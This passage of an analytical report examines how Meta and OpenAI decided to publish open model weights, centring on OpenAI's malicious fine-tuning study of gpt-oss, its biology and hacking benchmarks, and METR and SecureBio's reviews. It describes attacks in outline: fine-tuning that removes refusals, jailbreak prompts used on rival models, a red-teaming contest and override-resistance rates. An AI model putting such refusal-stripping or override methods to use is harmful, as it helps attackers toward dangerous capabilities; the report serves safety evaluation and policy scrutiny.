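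Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases met them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). This could be a useful check, because under the April framework the chief AI officer both supervises the assessments and can approve the deployment. For open weights, though, the board would have to complete its review before publication, because if it found a problem afterwards, it could influence only the next model.

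Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had given the model extra safety training "for that reason". Meta had also evaluated the model under its framework, by then renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and found that the model met the thresholds for release.

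Users can remove the extra training. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model and training it with reinforcement learning. Customers have legitimate reasons to adapt models, but this makes the altered version the important one to test. If Muse Spark Open was rated moderate before Meta added any safeguards, losing them should not matter much under the framework. If it was rated high, the release depended on safeguards that may not last. The launch post doesn't give that rating.

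Meta put detailed results in a model card and wrote that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". When weights are published before the full report, outsiders can read it only after the decision to release them has become permanent. A delay of a few weeks is tolerable for a hosted model because the company can still act on outside criticism of the report. Meta also designed the release to run on two desktop computers, so users depend less on hosting companies that might notice abuse.

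However, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model for at least two months before publishing its weights, which gave the company time to change its mind, as Mistral had with Large 4. Meta seems to be keeping the same choice open for the next version, since *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3.

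Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, is the best candidate for a model that Meta has withheld partly for safety. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wants to keep it proprietary and that Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, cited security and performance. But a company would make the same choice if it wanted to sell its best model and give away a weaker one. In April, Meta promised to report each frontier model's risk level in every plausible form of deployment. A high risk rating for an open release of Muse Wonder would support the safety explanation, while a moderate rating would suggest performance or business reasons.

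## OpenAI's reasons for delaying and then releasing gpt-oss

Of the four developers, only OpenAI appears to have postponed an open-weight release because it could not take the weights back afterward. Altman announced the postponement in July 2025, three and a half weeks before the company published gpt-oss. By then OpenAI had not published a language model's weights in six years.

### Two delays

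OpenAI returned to open weights under pressure from competitors. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download and run. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) describes this as a challenge to American companies that had no open model. In a Reddit Q&A that January, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source.

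On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. Singh reported for Reuters that OpenAI still had decisions to make and planned events where developers could give feedback and later try prototypes. Altman had therefore promised a release before anyone could know what attackers could do with the finished model. That gave OpenAI a reason to hope for reassuring test results, although he had not set a date.

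The Decoder reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model by the end of June, but Altman postponed it until later in the summer. He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. This was an ordinary product delay, and OpenAI might just as readily have delayed a hosted model for the same reason.

On 11 July Altman postponed the model again, days before its planned launch. He wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and didn't know how long this would take. He gave permanence as a reason, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, called the model "phenomenal" but said the bar for an open release was high. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over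 safety concerns* (2025). Deprecating a hosted model means retiring it, usually in favour of a newer one.

Altman did not say which tests were missing. An account by METR (2025), a group that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, suggests that work did remain. OpenAI first showed METR and other reviewers the results of fine-tuning o4-mini, one of its hosted models, and then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in light of their advice. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. The actual launch came about that long after the planned one, but METR does not give dates for its review, so this may be a coincidence.

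Meta had also held back the 34B version of Llama 2 because it lacked time to red-team the model, and apparently never released it, but Meta did release the stronger 70B version on launch day. OpenAI delayed its whole release, so permanence had at least some effect on the timing. Whether permanence could have stopped the release altogether depends on what OpenAI tested and what result it would have considered unacceptable.

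### The model card's two questions

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI based its approach to testing on the fact that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. A determined attacker could train the model to bypass its refusals or "directly optimize for harm". Such training may also give the model new skills, so testing it with only its refusals removed would miss part of the danger.

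OpenAI had earlier told the NTIA, in a comment quoted in the gpt-oss model card, that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the ways "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

It began with gpt-oss-120b as supplied. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, a model reaches High capability when it significantly increases existing routes to such harm. The unmodified model fell short of that level in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI then asked two further questions:

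1. Could attackers fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

To answer the first question, about absolute risk, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered versions stayed below High. To answer the second, about marginal risk, OpenAI ran biology tests on other open models. On most tests, at least one of them scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without such fine-tuning.

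The second answer depended on timing. In an assessment by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the best rival open model at the time. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the process. OpenAI confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art only after adding them to the comparison. If it had released gpt-oss before those two models came out, its answer might have been different.

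OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), states that the findings "informed our decision to release". It doesn't explain who made the decision or whether a High result would have prevented the release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework implies that a High capability rating should have kept the gpt-oss weights private, though OpenAI did not say so in the model card. The framework requires highly capable models to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had acknowledged that attackers could remove a published model's refusals and that it could not add further safeguards after release.

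OpenAI did use one safeguard that lasts longer than refusal training. It filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data, much as Zuckerberg had suggested in 2024. But OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, a hosted model, so the permanence of an open-weight release does not seem to have prompted the filtering.

### What the launch post left out

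| | Launch post | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Attackers may fine-tune the model after release | OpenAI also cannot add safeguards or revoke access |
| Effect on open models | The models "push the frontier" of open-weight reasoning | The release is unlikely to advance biological capabilities significantly |
| Main benefits | Lower cost, local control, wider access and safety research | Customisation, health care in poorer settings and safety research |

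At launch, OpenAI stated outright only in the model card that it could not recall the models once they were released. In the launch post, which more people presumably read, OpenAI wrote that safety mattered particularly for open models but did not mention this. OpenAI was probably not trying to hide the fact, since the post links to the card and Altman had said the same thing publicly in July.

The two claims about the frontier are compatible, because one concerns reasoning in general and the other biology. But they are in some tension, since better reasoning and tool use help with many subjects, including dangerous ones, and gpt-oss-120b had the highest score of any open model on some of the biosecurity tests.

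OpenAI made most of its case for releasing the models in the launch post. Companies and governments could run them on their own hardware, keep sensitive data there and adapt them to their work. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI also hoped to reach emerging markets and small organisations that could not afford hosted models, and to spread "democratic AI rails" by offering an American alternative. In the model card, it highlighted global health, where cost and privacy matter. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6, close to the 59.8 scored by o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time.

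These benefits are substantial, but most of them come from running a model locally, and a clinic would have them even if OpenAI could recall the clinic's copy. In practice, a developer that publishes weights cannot let users run a model locally without giving up the ability to recall it. Zuckerberg had advertised the developer's loss of control as a benefit in itself, which OpenAI did not do in either document.

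### After the download

OpenAI issued a usage policy for the models alongside the Apache 2.0 licence, but it could enforce the policy no better than Meta could enforce its licence terms.

OpenAI advised developers that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It chose the name "model card" over "system card" because other people would build systems with gpt-oss and make their own decisions about safety. Mensch had divided responsibility similarly at Mistral. OpenAI, however, first tested the worst case itself and told developers about weaknesses they would have to address.

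The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at resisting users' attempts to override a developer's instructions. In one test, the 120b model resisted 78% of attempts and the 20b model 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that written instructions might therefore be a less effective defence for developers, but said they could fine-tune the models to resist attacks they encountered. It also told developers not to show users the models' unfiltered reasoning. OpenAI had avoided training that reasoning to look acceptable so that researchers could monitor it for misbehaviour.

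On launch day OpenAI also opened a red-teaming challenge with $500,000 in prizes, and promised to publish a report afterwards and a set of tests based on confirmed findings. The challenge ran on Kaggle, a competition website, and attracted over 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a research centre whose team placed in the top 20. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the participant ndurner, describes a closing event where the prize-winning teams presented their work. Some participants published their own write-ups, but it is not clear that OpenAI ever published its report or the tests.

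Infosecurity Magazine reported that the challenge was for gpt-oss-20b, whereas OpenAI had done its malicious fine-tuning on the 120b model. The challenge therefore did not test the main result behind the release.

A company that runs gpt-oss in a product could use a finding from the challenge to add a filter or retrain its copy, and OpenAI could use it to improve its next model, but neither would change an attacker's copy. Publishing the finding might show an attacker a new way to get forbidden answers, although an attacker who can fine-tune the refusals away has little need for one.

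In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) described the contest as part of a change in how the field evaluates models "alongside rapid product releases". OpenAI could instead have run the contest on its own servers before publishing the weights, when a serious finding could still have stopped the release.

### The unpublished threshold

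The release depended on gpt-oss-120b not reaching High capability, but OpenAI had not published clear criteria for that level. METR had marked the lack of criteria as an urgent concern before the release and raised it again afterwards. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them.

OpenAI also told METR that it rates models through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. When OpenAI rates a model it is about to publish, it should disregard safeguards that users can remove. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the Safety Advisory Group gave such safeguards.

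The most serious objection to the decision to release gpt-oss is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result when it already wanted to publish the model, and it could not correct a mistake afterwards.

Outside review only partly answered this objection. METR examined how OpenAI had tested the model, not whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an earlier draft of the fine-tuning paper from the discussion of thresholds, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

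In OpenAI's defence, it ran the test that matters most for a permanent release, and it had better training tools than almost any attacker. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations. OpenAI also publicly delayed the release while competitors were releasing models. Withholding gpt-oss would have prevented hospitals and small firms from using it, while attackers could still have used Qwen or Kimi. No developer can prove that a model will be safe forever, so requiring such proof would rule out every open release, even of a very weak model.

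This defence is convincing about the effort OpenAI made, and probably about the outcome. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High, although METR described o3 as close to High in biology. But the defence doesn't resolve the complaint about thresholds. If OpenAI had published the thresholds before the final tests, outsiders could have judged whether any realistic result would have stopped the release.

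### Later open-weight releases

In October 2025 OpenAI published two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which check text against a policy that a developer writes. It made them by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models, without adding data on biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) therefore concludes that the earlier worst-case study "cross applies" to the new models. This is reasonable, since an attacker would gain little by starting from them when the originals were already available. OpenAI did not recommend using the new models as chatbots, but it tested how they behaved in that role because it could not prevent people from using open models that way.

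In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a much smaller model that marks names, addresses, passwords and other personal details so that software can remove them. OpenAI presented it as a way for developers to protect privacy from the start. The misuse and risk sections of the model card (OpenAI, 2026) do not mention permanence or malicious fine-tuning. The misuse they describe is mostly trusting the filter too much. A thief could also use it to search stolen files for passwords, but that danger is modest compared with those OpenAI had tested for in gpt-oss, so a full worst-case study would have been excessive.

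OpenAI lists no open-weight model among its main releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, a period in which it launched GPT-6 Astra and several other hosted models.

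## The adversarial fine-tuning OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss

Eric Wallace and four colleagues at OpenAI published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* on the day the company released gpt-oss. They wrote that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about how dangerous an attacker could make the model. The criticism is slightly unfair to Google, which had measured Gemma 2's hacking ability, and to Meta, which had given its hacking testers an unmoderated Llama 3.1. But neither company had described training its own model to be more dangerous, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

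Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned it in biology and hacking, a procedure it called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The fine-tuned models mostly scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High capability. In biology, they generally scored slightly higher than the best open models from other developers.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect training data in a dangerous field and has good software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They also assumed that the attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and so has to start with someone else's weights.

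Few people who might misuse a downloaded model are this well equipped. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, and thezvi put the cost at $4.2 million to $8.4 million in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. An attacker at the top of the assumed range could therefore rent enough computing power to repeat the original training run, and would mainly lack OpenAI's data and know-how.

OpenAI's researchers used the company's most effective internal methods and the same training software it uses for its reasoning models. Some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. If they could not make gpt-oss very dangerous this way, an attacker with fewer resources who tried the same thing would probably fail too.

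But people other than attackers might also improve the model. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the new weights, a case it considered outside the study's scope. An attacker could download that version and benefit from the start-up's work without the skill or money that Wallace and colleagues assumed attackers would have. They recognised that dangerous abilities can be a by-product of harmless training, but did not test what a better-resourced company might produce.

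### Removing refusals and adding skills

The first kind of fine-tuning removed the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and after some mild adjustment it did about as well as before on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. People familiar with open models would have expected this, since users had removed the refusals from Llama 2 within two days.

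This step was still necessary because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on one of the biology tests because it would not answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had the same problem when it evaluated a later model. Two of the models it used for comparison refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests, but scored higher than the later model on the ones they answered.

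In the second kind of fine-tuning, the researchers tried to make the model better at one dangerous subject, either biology or hacking. For biology, they used a mixture of public and internal questions to train it to search the web as it reasoned. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and practice challenges. They expected targeted improvements rather than a dramatic change, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning.

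OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third danger that its Preparedness Framework tracks. A model has High capability in this area if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss was far from that level and that a little more training would not get it there, since its original training already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI still ran its self-improvement tests on the released model and on the version without refusals. It reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and o3 scored 69.1% on a test of fixing real software faults.

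Their argument is plausible, and the hacking results later gave it some support, because further training on hacking barely helped. But OpenAI did not attempt the fine-tuning that would have confirmed it.

### The biology tests

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues measured this only indirectly, using written tests of the steps where people tend to get stuck. Most of these tests contain nothing harmful in themselves.

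| Test | Task | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or at the bench | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers on what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (upper baseline) | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
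| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Within the margin of error of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Clearly ahead of all three |

The experts were mostly biologists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. Only a fifth of them beat a score at the 80th percentile. The consensus score on Tacit Knowledge uses the answer that most experts chose for each question. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile, whereas OpenAI calls it a consensus score in the model card. The fine-tuned model scored below both the 54% and the median, so the difference in labels doesn't affect the result.

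For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced mistakes and described the failed outcome. They chose procedures that were not available online, or changed several steps in published ones, so that a model could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. OpenAI used one question from each of 52 procedures to compare the models with 12 experts.

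### What fine-tuning achieved in biology

Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's biology scores. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so an attacker could get much of it without the full seven-figure budget. Uncensored copies of open models are common, and gpt-oss could already use a browser before this fine-tuning. The researchers also asked the model the same question many times and took its most common answer, but this did not improve its score on Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they reported the results.

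The fine-tuned model did well on written biology questions. It scored far above the experts on Gryphon Free Response, and on Tacit Knowledge it beat the 80th percentile of individual experts but not the expert consensus. It scored below the experts on both tests of working out why an experiment had failed, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill. A novice trying to do harm is likely to make mistakes in the laboratory, so a model that cannot find those mistakes is much less useful to them.

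Wallace and colleagues found that a fine-tuned, near-final version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get out of the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. In OpenAI's model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge too.

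The comparison with other open models was less even. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, or give them a browser. It instead used prompts designed to get past their refusals, which is cruder than training the refusals away. These models might have scored higher with the same treatment as gpt-oss, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had.

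Wallace and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using the released gpt-oss without a browser. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near its level. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the released model did significantly better than all three rivals. This counts against the claim that the release added little, because TroubleshootingBench was the test least open to memorisation and measured the skill that models most lacked. gpt-oss still scored below the experts.

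Thezvi was not entirely convinced by OpenAI's claim that newer Chinese models had caught up. Thezvi wrote that one comparison "sure looks to me like a potentially substantial jump", though the jump was less prominent on other tests.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio also examined the fine-tuned gpt-oss for OpenAI, using four benchmarks:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens.
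- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about common laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix experiments with viruses that have gone wrong.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that only a few specialists could answer.

On average across these tests, the fine-tuned models scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing, according to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For R1 with browsing, the testers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. Giving R1 browsing removed one of the advantages gpt-oss had in OpenAI's own tests, although nobody had fine-tuned R1 to cause harm. SecureBio's comparison did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished.

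Matching o3 was a considerable achievement. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the test and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in each expert's field. The original test includes laboratory photographs, but gpt-oss cannot read images, so OpenAI's researchers gave all the models 101 questions that did not require them.

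SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss on longer tasks, including biological design and multi-step work, and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio placed it below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". The model could therefore match o3 on short questions but be less useful throughout a project. OpenAI also said that the way R1 used its browser introduced some uncertainty.

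### The reduced biology data

Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size before training gpt-oss. If this had worked, it would have been a valuable safeguard for a permanent release.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training had weakened its performance in biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not undergone the same reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way as gpt-oss's and expected o4-mini to do better in biology. It did not, and gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

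OpenAI's researchers concluded that the reduction in biology training texts had not produced "easy wins". They also suggested a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may not gain much by training the model on extra biology texts. But half of a large collection may still contain nearly everything a model needs to learn, and an attacker could gain more from the few documents that describe something dangerous. The researchers acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that restoring the hazardous documents might improve the model further, but they did not try it.

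The experiment is therefore evidence against halving ordinary biology data as a safeguard. It is much weaker evidence about filtering out hazardous documents, because the comparison was designed to test a cut in general biology data.

### Hacking challenges

To improve the model's hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges came from high-school and college competitions and an uncategorised set. The researchers kept professional-level challenges for the final test. The model had a terminal with standard security tools and a browser that could not open pages containing the solutions.

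The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reported in the model card that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out an entire attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that none solved a scenario even then. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, but they expected that a professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

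Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's performance much less in hacking than in biology, and the researchers could partly explain why. The model never refused during the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not help. Even after training with the browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misunderstood time limits, wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Sometimes it stopped early and guessed. OpenAI had already trained extensively for these general skills, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that practice at hacking failed to improve them.

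This explanation makes the low score more credible because it shows that the model attempted the tasks and failed. Better software for keeping track of a long task might help with several of these faults and raise the score without anyone teaching the model more about security. This is one reason to doubt that a result from August 2025 would hold for years.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3 and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

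An attacker can also let the model try again until it succeeds. The researchers already counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate the effect of many more, they fitted a curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on a single attempt, and α (alpha) adjusts for similarity between attempts. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt raises pass@k by less.

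In a hypothetical example where p is 0.2, ten attempts would give a pass rate of 89% if α were 1. If α were 0.5, the ten attempts would be equivalent to only about three independent ones, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2, and the pass rate would be 51%.

Wallace and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach 75%. They called the estimate naive, and it is only rough, since it assumes the curve keeps its shape well beyond the usual number of attempts.

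They thought hundreds of attempts would deter someone attacking a live system, where each failure risks detection, but might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own machines. Open weights matter in the second case because no developer could notice the attempts.

### How close the study came to the worst case

At launch, Wallace said the study was meant to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Yet OpenAI wrote in the model card that its hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better tools or training could raise them. The statements are easier to reconcile if the upper bound refers to the attacker the study assumed. The study gives a fairly generous estimate of what that attacker could have achieved with the methods of mid-2025, but it cannot establish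 the most that anyone will ever achieve with the weights.

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had obtained better results by having several agents divide a task between them. They also did not combine gpt-oss with other models.

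Some scores, especially in hacking, also had margins of error several percentage points wide, so the study could have missed a real difference between two models that looked equal.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little to existing risks is stronger than the evidence that its absolute risk was low. The researchers could have missed some of gpt-oss's abilities, but they tried much harder to draw them out than they did with rival open models. Where a rival still came close, the release probably added little risk. The assessment of absolute risk has no similar safeguard, because any ability the researchers missed would make gpt-oss seem less dangerous than it was.

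Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave added harm more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company had no meaningful way to intervene after release. By the time *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026, its abstract described the "net new harm" as limited and no longer included the statement that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

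Test scores also leave out practical differences between models. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end chip, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. Thezvi noted that gpt-oss would be faster, cheaper and easier to run, though it was not clear whether this mattered to people planning serious harm. But gpt-oss often makes things up. In a test of factual questions without browsing, it answered wrongly 78% of the time, and a novice may not notice a wrong instruction. The paper mentions both ease of use and false answers as factors it did not measure.

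The largest gap in the biology testing is that no novices used the fine-tuned model. OpenAI defines High capability by how much a model helps novices, but its tests measured how well the model answered questions by itself. A novice might be unable to follow a high-scoring model's answers in a laboratory, or might get real help from a model with a middling score. Meta had tested Llama 3.1 with people, but without first fine-tuning it for biology. Neither company compared novices using a maliciously fine-tuned model with a group that had only the internet.

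### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers read an early draft and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

In response to the review, OpenAI added training data on debugging laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and corrected a version of ProtocolQA that, according to METR, had overestimated how well models performed. Reviewers also asked for a check on ProtocolQA, so OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench, the only biology test on which gpt-oss clearly beat its open rivals.

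However, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the training or the tests, and were feasible within 14 working days using data OpenAI could obtain. The time limit ruled out, for example, a laboratory study with novices, which would have taken far longer. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account.

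OpenAI and METR counted the recommendations differently:

| | All recommendations | Urgent recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, counting all reviewers | Acted on 11 of 22 | Acted on 9 of 12 |
| METR, counting only its own | 8 of 17 implemented, 1 partly addressed | 5 of 6 implemented, 1 partly addressed |

The counts differ mostly because OpenAI included everyone's recommendations, while METR included only its own. METR wrote that OpenAI had reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, which matches METR's table if the partly addressed recommendation counts as adopted.

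But the totals aren't fully consistent. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, which leaves five for the other reviewers, yet it made only six of the 12 urgent ones, which leaves the others with six. OpenAI may have split or relabelled some recommendations, and the discrepancy is too small to affect the findings. The more substantial disagreement is over whether OpenAI clarified its criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had, but METR considered that recommendation only partly addressed.

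OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations, which presumably came from the other reviewers, since METR found all six of its own at least partly addressed:

- One reviewer wanted the best-of-several method applied to every test. OpenAI had tried it on some and expected little from repeating it.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it captures real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because nothing else measured the same skill.
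- OpenAI also declined to estimate how far an open model could help by answering the questions that hosted models refuse. It said that hosted models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which were harmless, so the exercise would reveal little.

The third recommendation deserved more attention. An attacker could use a stronger hosted model for the harmless parts of a project and an uncensored gpt-oss for the rest. The combination might be more useful than either model alone. OpenAI was right that its harmless questions could not measure this, but that was a limitation of its tests.

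Outside reactions were mostly favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited OpenAI with doing some fine-tuning, seeking useful feedback and reporting which advice it had rejected, according to thezvi. Adler also recalled that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, but did not keep the promise and later removed it. David Manheim, who opposes publishing frontier models' weights, thought OpenAI had released gpt-oss "as responsibly as possible", but called this "a very low bar".

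### Using o3 to judge what counts as High

OpenAI's conclusion about absolute risk relied heavily on comparing gpt-oss with o3. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more dangerous than o3, and o3 is below High capability, then gpt-oss is also below High. The tests reasonably support the first premise, but the second depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

That rating appears to have been a close call in biology. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The model later scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench as well. The case for rating o3 below High therefore seems to have depended largely on its difficulty finding faults in laboratory procedures, which is why METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had dropped that test, as another reviewer suggested, it would have lost much of the evidence that o3 was below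 High.

Correcting mistakes is a reasonable skill to emphasise, since novices who cannot do it are unlikely to succeed. But outsiders don't know how much a model would have to improve at it to be rated High, because OpenAI published the expert scores for its tests but not how many of those scores a model would have to exceed. METR wrote that developers should ideally publish fixed thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggested that developers could revise their thresholds regularly if they showed the new ones to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

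*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* had made a similar complaint about one of OpenAI's hosted models, saying it was "very unclear" how the company thought test results translated into risk, or which results would concern it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests of gpt-oss but still saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have met OpenAI's definition of High, thezvi reported. Greenblatt still thought releasing the model would make people safer on balance.

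OpenAI was more cautious about two hosted models from the same summer. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model, which it launched within days of gpt-oss. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach".

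Both hosted models were presumably more capable than gpt-oss, so the different ratings may have been justified. But a precautionary High rating was also less of an obstacle to releasing them, because OpenAI could add safeguards and still launch. The same rating for gpt-oss would have required OpenAI to keep the weights private or find safeguards that an attacker could not remove. Yet the case for precaution was stronger with gpt-oss, because OpenAI could revise its judgement of a hosted model after launch but could not recall released weights. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how much doubt about gpt-oss would have led OpenAI to rate it High as well.

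## Whether other open models lower the bar for a permanent release

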